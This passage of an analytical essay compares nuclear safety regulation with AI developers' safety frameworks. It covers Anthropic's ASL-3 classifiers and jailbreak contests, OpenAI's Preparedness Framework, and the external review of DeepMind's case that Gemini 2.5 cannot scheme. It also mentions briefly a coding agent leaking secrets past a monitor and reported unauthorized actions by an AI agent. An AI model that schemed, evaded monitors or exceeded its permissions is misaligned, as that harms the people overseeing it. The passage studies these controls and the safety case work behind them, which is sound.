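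The staff concluded that filters would not reduce the risk of death to people living nearby enough to count as a substantial improvement. In its simulations, nobody died of radiation soon after the accident, and the cancer risk was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. But the same study found that filters would reduce the area of uninhabitable land and the number of people forced to stay away. So the result depended on which harms counted toward a substantial improvement as well as on how likely the accidents were. The analysis also left out sabotage and terrorism, an omission that would be much harder to defend for an AI system whose main danger is misuse.

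That August the commissioners voted 3–1 against seeking public comment on requiring filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who had pressed for them. Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) contrasts this with Japan, where regulators made filters a condition of restarting such reactors. The staff attributed the difference to how the benefit was judged: most other countries required only that filters help in a severe accident, whereas the American analysis multiplied that benefit by the low probability of such an accident.

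The American decision was defensible on its own terms, given the extra water supply and the revised frequency. The large change in the staff's estimate in under three years is less reassuring. For the wider question, the vents matter more than the filters, because the NRC ordered them even though neither a fixed test nor its own best-estimate calculation required them.

### Using risk figures to remove a control

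Operators can use the same kind of analysis to ask for fewer restrictions. Since the mid-1980s the NRC has granted changes to operating limits based partly on probabilistic analysis. In 2005, for example, the agency proposed changing the condition that some plants must reach when they can't meet a limit. The operator would have to assess and manage the risk (Federal Register, 2005).

The NRC's main guidance on such requests is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to the basis on which the agency licensed a plant. Regulatory Guide 1.177, the source of the outage formula, applies the same approach to operating limits. Under Guide 1.174, a proposed change should satisfy five principles:

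- It meets current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defense in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The operator monitors what happens afterward.

Only the requirement for a small increase in risk has numbers attached:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | What the NRC normally does |
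|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, unless the plant's total risk may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider the change |

The figures for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. A change that falls within the figures is considered, not automatically approved, because it can still fail one of the other principles. The guide also tells operators to track the combined effect of their changes. Otherwise an operator could raise the risk by about 8 in a million through nine changes that each add 0.9 in a million and so stay in the top row.

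According to unsigned slides in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, the NRC refused to give the power company Duke two more years to comply with a fire-protection standard. It refused because the added risk was about 4 times the largest acceptable increase for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the largest for a plant with high total risk. Given the guide's figures, both multiples imply an increase of about 4 in 100,000 a year.

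The vent filter shows why the guide doesn't rely on numbers alone. Suppose one of the 31 reactors already had a filter and its operator wanted to remove it. The figure for core damage would not increase, because a filter does nothing to prevent core damage. The figure for early releases would probably hardly change either, because in the accidents the staff studied, the release came late enough for people nearby to leave. The numbers alone would therefore allow the removal, and any objection would have to be based on the principle of defense in depth.

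British safety specialists call the equivalent argument "reverse ALARP", usually as a criticism. An operator argues that it may remove an existing control because the cost of keeping it is grossly disproportionate to the small risk it averts. The argument is open to several objections, although its wording is close to that of *Edwards*.

Operators have a duty to reduce risk, so being comfortably below the legal limit does not entitle an operator to let risk rise to save money elsewhere. An operator's existing use of a control is also good evidence that the control is practicable. If similar sites keep the same control, the operator has to explain why its site is different.

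Another objection is that the sacrifice should include only the cost of keeping an installed control, because most of its total cost is money the operator has already spent and can't recover. In the American figures for filters, installing one cost $15 million, but running it for 25 years cost only $1.1 million in present value, compared with a benefit of $1.34 million. Buying a filter was therefore hard to justify, but a plant that already had one had good reason to keep it, even with no extra weight on safety.

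Despite these objections, an operator can sometimes justify removing a control. The danger may no longer exist, as when a company stops using the coding agent for a risky task. The control may need replacing, which makes its full cost relevant again. Or it may never have worked, as American regulators concluded about some of their requirements on combustible gas. In such cases the operator is correcting the analysis rather than trading safety for money.

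### Whether removal should need stronger evidence than addition

American and British law place the burden of proof differently. In the United States, whoever wants a change must justify it. The NRC has to show under the backfit rule that a new control is worth imposing, and the operator has to show under Guide 1.174 that relaxing an existing one adds little risk. This favors whatever is already in place, so two plants that are identical except that only one has a filter might both be entitled to stay as they are. In Britain, the operator has to justify both not adding a control and relaxing an existing one.

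One argument for judging additions and removals by the same standard is that a control that prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year prevents the same amount whether the company is considering adding it or removing it. A bias toward keeping controls also lets useless ones pile up and take time and attention from the useful ones.

That argument is right about how to value risk, but it overlooks uncertainty. Suppose a monitor costs $500,000 a year to run, and the best estimate is that it prevents $300,000 of harm. There is also a 5% chance that the estimate misses something and the monitor really prevents $20 million a year. The expected benefit is then

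0.95 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $20 million ≈ $1.3 million

so the monitor is worth having. A company without one can install it now, with no further research. A company that already has one and wants to remove it must first gather enough evidence to bring the 5% down to about 1%, at which point the expected benefit equals the cost. Both companies value harm in the same way and use the same figures. Removal needs more evidence simply because a small doubt can overturn a low estimate.

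It makes sense for the organization that asks to remove a control to supply the proof, because it usually saves money by the removal and knows more about the system than the reviewer does. Adopting an unnecessary control is also easier to reverse than removing a necessary one. A company can drop an unnecessary control later, having lost some money, but if it drops a necessary one, it may discover the mistake through the accident the control was meant to prevent.

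None of this holds for a control that creates serious risks of its own. An AI monitor that copies every conversation to one database protects against a misbehaving agent, but it also lets a thief steal every conversation from one place. Adding the monitor could do harm, so that decision needs evidence too. So does installing expensive hardware that can't be resold, because the company can't recover the money if it changes its mind. Stronger evidence should be required for whichever choice is harder to reverse and could do more damage if the analysis is wrong, which for most controls on dangerous systems means removing the control.

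If a control is very hard to remove, a company will hesitate to adopt it voluntarily, especially when the evidence for it is thin. Writing down the conditions for removal at the start reduces this problem. The company with the coding agent could require the second engineer's approval for a year, record every harmful change that the second engineer catches after the first missed it, and agree in advance on the number of catches that would justify stopping. If the second engineer catches nothing in 3,000 changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such catches. The company could then drop the approval for routine code, where a missed change takes a few hours to repair. It would still need a different argument for code that could cause a $1 billion loss, because even one such failure in 100,000 changes would be far too many.

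## How AI developers have added and relaxed controls

An AI developer's safety framework serves the same role as deterministic analysis for a reactor, because it requires specified safeguards once a model meets a fixed threshold, regardless of how likely an attack is. A safeguard added before a model meets the threshold is like a pump that a reactor operator installs but no design-basis analysis relies on. The developer needs another justification for adding it and can usually reverse that decision without anyone else's approval.

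### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

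The evidence was concerning but inconclusive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some practice tasks related to such weapons. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to synthesize "something like COVID".

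Anthropic called applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 a precaution and noted that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the policy also required the higher standard whenever the company had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Read literally, the policy required ASL-3 even if the result was inconclusive, so Anthropic was probably less free to release Opus 4 without it than "precaution" suggests.

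An earlier decision was more clearly voluntary. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which was far enough below the threshold not to need the stricter safeguards, Anthropic decided to apply them to its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were required and to start finding their faults early. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) was also voluntary. It assessed the risk of misaligned actions by Opus 4, although the model fell below the threshold that would have required such a report.

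The main new control was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact and offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without safeguards. One of these controls caps outgoing traffic, as in the coding-agent example. The cap works because the weights are a very large file.

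Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these measures were enough. It says that nobody can yet confidently estimate the chance of such an attack or the expected damage. The company therefore interpreted its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It rejected a reading that would require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose costs were disproportionate to their benefits.

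This resembles ALARP but is easier to satisfy, because the costs need only be disproportionate to the benefits, rather than grossly disproportionate. Anthropic estimated neither the costs nor the benefits, so a reviewer can't tell how expensive a control would have to be before the company rejected it.

There was better evidence that the classifiers were hard to get past. In a public contest against earlier versions, 339 people got the model to answer the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got it to answer all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to beat because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests.

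Anthropic alone could withdraw the safeguards, and said it might do so if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. This condition is sensible but has no deadline, so a provisional control like this can last indefinitely if nobody can design a test to show whether the condition is met. Samadi's *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* examines a passage from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, nine months later, in which the company was still discussing uncertainty about this threshold and the proxy tasks used to test it.

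Critics objected more to Anthropic's changing commitments than to the safeguards themselves. Obsolete points out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the warning signs that a model was approaching it. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. In the same month as the release, Anthropic also widened the group of insiders whom its ASL-3 security did not have to stop, which had explicitly included only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Because a company can add a control and loosen the rules for it at almost the same time, a reviewer needs to compare the current framework with earlier versions.

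### What the classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic on Anthropic's website and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks by checking traffic in stages, much as OpenAI's internal monitoring does. A probe screens every exchange with very little extra computation because it reads internal activity that the model has already computed. Only the second stage, which includes a larger classifier, can trigger a refusal. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that did not affect users.

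Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system uses a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the previous generation of classifiers. The new system therefore uses 1.5 ÷ 40 = 3.75% of the previous generation's compute. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds roughly 0.9%.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models and handles ten million requests a day. Suppose also that its classifiers protect against a $200 billion disaster, which is near the bottom of what OpenAI's framework counts as severe economic harm. The last row shows how much the classifiers must at least reduce the yearly chance of that disaster to justify their computing cost.

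| | Early classifiers | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Requests refused per day | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 0.9% |
| Yearly computing cost | $237 million | $9 million |
| Reduction in yearly risk needed | 1 in 840 | 1 in 22,000 |

Much weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify the cheaper system. Research that lowers the cost of a control can therefore settle whether to adopt it, even if nobody improves the risk estimate. LongPort, summarizing a January 2026 essay by Amodei, puts the increase in running costs at about 5%, which would be $50 million a year in this example. To justify that cost, the classifiers would have to reduce the risk by 1 in 4,000. The 5% may cover a different set of classifiers from those in either paper.

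The table doesn't show the effect on people whose harmless requests are refused. Suppose that one request in a million, or ten a day, comes from someone planning an attack. If the successor catches all ten, it also refuses 4,990 harmless requests. The average rate also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread among users. If all the refusals fall on the 1% of traffic that concerns biology, the successor would refuse 5% of a biologist's requests, and the early classifiers would have refused 38%.

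Anthropic deals with this partly through exemptions. It can lift some of the classifiers' restrictions for organizations it already has a relationship with, if it has checked that they are legitimate, reasonably secure and compliant with the usage policy. This probably works better for university laboratories than for independent researchers. It also makes an exempt organization's login details valuable to attackers, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked ones on black markets.

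Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broader restrictions. The company rerouted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and covertly limited the model's help with developing other frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected to Anthropic quietly downgrading requests. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic then made the restriction on AI development visible and apologized for making "the wrong trade-off".

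A hidden restriction is harder for an attacker to study, which is the best reason to hide it. But a researcher who unknowingly gets a worse answer may build on it, and can't report a mistaken restriction without knowing it exists. The company then loses its best source of information about the harm the control does to legitimate users.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High" models

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High for biological and chemical risks, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for hacking risks.

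The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 attaches different requirements to each finding:

| Finding | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| High for biological or chemical weapons | Secure the model during development; add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| High for hacking | The same, and add safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
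| Critical for either | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |

If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards before a formal finding. When test results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for deeper testing. Treating the model as High is stricter, because the safeguards must be in place at launch even if the deeper tests haven't produced an answer.

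Adding the safeguards first is an easier mistake to reverse than leaving them out. If they prove unnecessary, some biologists and security professionals will have received less help than they could safely have had. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group must recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This favors less disruptive controls but sets no limit on disruption. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reverse it, and a board committee oversees the process.

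On September 1, 2026, OpenAI formally found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It began releasing the model two days later and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The framework required strong safeguards at that level, so OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough, but not that their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. Under the 2025 text, it also needed to have specified what safeguards a Critical model requires, and a reviewer of Astra's release should ask to see that specification.

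The formal finding also makes the limit harder to remove. OpenAI can drop a limit it adopted only as a precaution by concluding that the model was never High. But to give everyone Astra's full abilities, it would have to withdraw its finding, argue that other safeguards are sufficient, or change the framework.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted it to selected users. Fortune reports that this was partly because the model is good at getting past cybersecurity defenses.

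Anthropic appears to have adopted this control by choice, not because its policy required it. By April, the company had removed its unconditional commitment to stop when a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards, and it explained the control by how dangerous it judged this particular model to be. If so, Mythos is the clearest case of a developer making a large sacrifice for a control that no fixed rule required.

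The main drawback of holding Mythos back was lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said that the delay, from February to June, had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same help, but this advantage ends once a competitor releases an equally capable model. The size of a developer's lead therefore sets a rough upper limit on how much it can achieve by delaying a release on its own.

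In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with the subject restrictions described above instead of a limit on users. A fair comparison would require estimating how much risk remained under the new limits, since they were much harder to check than the old one. Checking the old limit meant confirming that the list of approved users was complete, but a filter on hacking questions has to recognize every disguised version of them.

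The US government also had power over Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the truce that followed the company's dispute with the Trump administration that summer. A government can thus impose a limit that a developer didn't choose and may not be able to lift alone.

### A training delay and a 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted more time to protect its models against theft and to improve their alignment. An earlier pause, in the summer, had followed two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay to January,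 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

At the same time, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

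The delay set Anthropic back, though nobody outside the company can measure by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks in launching models had been "costly". He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

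Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, but that may not mean investors thought the delay would cost little. Tech Trenches notes that a stock index was adding the company at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

Tech Trenches' more serious complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic set the original date, decides when the safety work is finished, and can end the pause when it is satisfied. The best outside evidence is a document that the company filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something. The November announcement therefore partly repeated what Anthropic had already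 disclosed.

The 14-day wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it influences its successors. How much it helps depends on how long problems take to find. Suppose that half of a new model's serious faults come to light within 30 days, and that discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The share found after t days is then

1 − 0.5^(t/30)

With invented percentages for illustration, a 14-day wait would catch about 28% of the faults, and the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would catch 75% to 88%. Anthropic could measure the real percentages by recording when it discovers each fault. An arbitrary waiting period would then become one based on evidence, much like a reactor's permitted repair time.

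The wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security or other safety topics, so Anthropic has to decide which research counts as safety research. This is hard because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. The exemption is still reasonable, because researchers need to use the model to examine it. But no one can check that the limit holds without separate records of the exempt work.

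### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls, according to Firstpost. The company removed that requirement in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning at the time that a pause by a single developer could result in "a world that is less safe".

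This argument works only if a careful developer's pause would add more risk from its rivals than it removes. Suppose the careful developer's models create a 1% yearly chance of disaster and a careless rival's create a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. A pause removes the 1%, so it makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk from 3% to more than 4%.

The rival might win the careful developer's customers and use the money to move faster. Safety researchers might lose access to the most capable models, and the rival might stop copying the careful developer's safety practices once that developer no longer leads the market. But the argument only holds if the effect is large, an increase of more than a third in this example, and nobody has measured it. The argument is also stronger for a long pause than for a short one, and for a developer whose own models are relatively safe.

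Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, because models could pass the quick tests while the evidence of real danger remained too weak to convince the public. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements alone, so a pledge to stop until it had protection against the most capable governments might have meant stopping indefinitely. If a company expects to break such a pledge, it is better to withdraw it openly.

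These reasons support changing the pledge, but they don't show that the risk of continuing is small. An American reactor operator who wants to relax a limit must show that any increase in risk is small, while Anthropic instead argues that its competitors are worse. The comparison is not entirely fair, since shutting one reactor doesn't make the next one more dangerous. But every AI developer can believe that it is the careful one, and each has a financial reason to do so. A pledge that no longer applies whenever competitors continue offers little protection in a competitive industry.

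Anthropic's conduct also weakens the claim that a developer can't realistically stop alone. Nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed a major training run by six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause. But the delay suggests that the company could have kept a narrower commitment, such as pausing for a fixed period when a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards aren't ready.

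### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI's framework allows for a particular kind of relaxation. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
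- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. Suppose 100 people a year would misuse OpenAI's model if it had no safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. A competitor then releases a similar model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 90 switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent only 10 people from getting help, but they still inconvenience as many legitimate users as before. The safeguards may therefore no longer be justified, even though OpenAI has changed neither them nor its model.

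The safeguards in this example still have some value. Ten people didn't switch, perhaps because they didn't know about the other model or couldn't run it. The safeguards make a larger difference if the competitor's model is less capable, which is possible even when both models count as High, because High covers a wide range of ability. If the competitor later adds safeguards or withdraws its model, some of the 80 will come back.

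OpenAI's conditions address part of this. OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor, so it would have to tighten its safeguards if the competitor improved its own. It must also acknowledge the decision publicly, which lets outsiders challenge it. These conditions offer better protection than an unwritten habit of following the market would.

The main weakness is that "meaningfully" applies to one company's decision at a time. Several small relaxations can add up to a large one, as with the ten assistants that each seemed to add almost nothing. The duty to stay safer than the competitor doesn't prevent this, because the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone else. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biological weapons, would make the total visible.

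Marginal risk can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the company invoking the clause. Under the framework, the advisory group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The three conditions don't apply to that provision, so OpenAI might accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without publicly acknowledging that it had relaxed anything.

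### Arguments from the benefits of release

Developers also defend releases, and sometimes looser controls, by citing AI's benefits to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He also says it is reckless to build AI too fast. In his later essay, he adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

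If he is even partly right, controls can lead to deaths as well as cost money. A hospital can't use a model to find flaws in its software while the developer withholds that model. A safety case that includes every harm from release but none from delay will lead to too many controls.

Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that a careful leader makes the whole field safer. Anthropic argues that staying near the front encourages competitors to copy its safety practices. He replies that it also encourages them to race toward more powerful AI. If even the best safety practices are still inadequate, he argues, this is a bad trade, and Anthropic's presence causes part of the danger it is supposed to reduce.

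An argument from benefits can also overstate the cost of a control by counting the whole benefit of AI instead of the part that the control would take away. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to the public, and a safeguard would delay its release by six weeks. The delay costs about 6/52 × $10 billion ≈ $1.15 billion, so weighing the full $10 billion against the risk overstates the cost almost ninefold. For a possible harm of $200 billion, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of that harm by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

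A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests would cost the public about $5 million a year in lost benefits if those requests were of average value. To justify that cost, it would need to reduce the yearly risk by only about 1 in 40,000. The refused requests may well be worth more than average, since some would come from people working on vaccines. If they were worth twenty times as much, the filter would still need to reduce the risk by only 1 in 2,000, so a developer could justify it with much weaker evidence than the delay would require.

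## What reviewers of a safety case look for

A developer that weighs a safeguard's cost against the risk it reduces usually estimates both itself, and often hopes for a particular answer. So a reviewer has to judge whether the reasoning would convince someone with no stake in the result.

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model, when used internally at Google, could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth (skill at acting unnoticed) and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 lacked the necessary combination.

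*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined that safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it independently and noted their concerns, then weighed the evidence, searched the literature and looked for counterclaims. They also brainstormed ways the conclusion could be false and developed the three most promising into structured counter-arguments. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues later tried to reuse DeepMind's case for an invented company and recorded many of the objections to it.

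### From the claim to its defeaters

A reviewer first asks whether the claim is precise enough to be proved wrong. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the outside reviewers assumed it meant more than $1 billion in damage. Under that definition, a $10 million loss that ruined a customer would not count as severe. "Basic situational awareness" was also vague enough that evaluators could choose tests to suit the conclusion they wanted.

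Reviewers also check whether the scenarios are complete. DeepMind assumed that every route from scheming to severe harm requires stealth, but an agent that acts faster than its supervisors can respond may not need it. Safety engineers normally list the routes to harm first and then show how they control each one. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but a reviewer can compare it with one from another field. Barrett and colleagues compared theirs with British guidance on employees who betray their employers, and found they had left out an AI that teaches new skills to a malicious employee and one that gives an outsider access to the company's data.

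The reviewer then asks whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. DeepMind's stealth tests were less realistic than actual use, and the human scores were so noisy that the comparison between people and the model reversed on two of the five tasks. The reviewers weighed this evidence by asking how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time because it hides its ability or gets poor prompts. If the model fails, a reviewer who was 50% confident that it lacks the ability should become only about 66% confident. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests supported its strongest claims only weakly.

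Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers often show that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those as safe. The reviewer should also ask for evidence about the baseline's safety.

Layers of protection should also fail independently, but an AI agent that helps build them can make them fail together. If the agent helps write two code scanners, both may miss the same flaws, and if it writes the tests for its own code, the tests may miss the faults it introduced. A reviewer therefore needs to know who or what produced each piece of evidence.

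The reviewer also checks that each operating limit follows from the argument and that the company can enforce it. For example, a company might promise to use only the model version it tested. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may update models without notice, so the company may be unable to keep that promise unless the supplier lets it stay on the old version.

Finally, the reviewer asks what would defeat the argument and what the developer has done about each defeater. Developers often list a defeater as "acknowledged", which only means that somebody has written the problem down. The developer should be able to point to new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. If it can't, the defeater is still open, and the reviewer has to say whether the decision depends on it.

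### Checking the two analyses together

The British nuclear regulator's safety assessment principles call for deliberately pessimistic assumptions in deterministic analysis and best estimates in probabilistic analysis. Reviewers therefore check whether the deterministic assumptions are pessimistic enough and whether the probabilistic ones are realistic. Exaggerating one danger in a probabilistic analysis can make another look unimportant. The principles also say that an operator should state where its safety case is optimistic or uncertain, as well as where it is cautious.

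In the United States, a team that did not build a nuclear plant's probabilistic model reviews it against an industry standard and records its shortcomings. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can then concentrate on those shortcomings and on the assumptions that matter most to the decision. A good peer review shows that the model is sound enough to use, but the agency decides whether to approve a change the operator requests by considering the risk estimate together with the rules, safety margins and defense in depth.

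Some errors appear only when a reviewer puts the two analyses side by side. In the event tree for the coding agent, the agent attempts two leaks a year, the monitor raises an alert for 90% of them, and staff stop three quarters of those in time. One reviewer tests the monitor and finds that it works. Another checks the tree and finds the arithmetic correct. But suppose the agent works day and night, while staff answer alerts for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. If attempts come at random times, staff stop

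2 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 40/168 ≈ 0.32 attempts a year

and about 1.7 leaks get through instead of 0.65. The safety case needs a limit on the agent's working hours or an automatic stop, and neither reviewer would have discovered this alone.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes.

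The Nimrod aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up its safety case, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire from a fuel leak, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours, and even that bound assumes that old aircraft leak no more than new ones. The record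 also doesn't show which fault will cause the first fire, and a safety case is supposed to identify such faults.

Having an independent adviser didn't prevent any of this. A reviewer who sees an independent firm's name on a safety case should ask which parts the firm checked, what it found and what changed as a result.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, warns of confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she describes resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

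The bias can spread to the regulator. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarizes Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present evidence to them, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, another specialist, asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair because these engineers also judge evidence from people who want approval, but it doesn't show that they are free of the bias.

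Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism of safety cases because it wrongly assumes that firms write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. If that is right, telling authors to be more objective won't solve the problem, and someone else has to argue against the safety case.

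### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Leveson's remedy is for safety engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe. The DeepMind reviewers did something similar when they wrote their counter-arguments. A reviewer of the coding agent might assume a password has leaked and work backward to how it could have happened, before reading the company's explanation of why it couldn't.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says these were meant to be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, among other things. Under a later proposal for frontier AI, decision-makers would consider the developer's safety case alongside a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. That objection seems weak, because the ministry rejected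 a replacement for safety cases, not a second document arguing the opposite side.

There is little evidence on how well adversarial review works. The DeepMind review produced serious objections, but nobody gave the same safety case to a second team with ordinary instructions and compared the results. Habli and colleagues say that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. Graydon and Holloway also found that proponents of methods for calculating confidence usually offer a plausible example instead of an experiment.

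Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. An organization could plant errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. It could also compare what two reviewers find when they work separately, as in this invented example:

- The first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists.
- The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, and so probably finds about half of all flaws.
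- That suggests about 20 flaws in total. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain.

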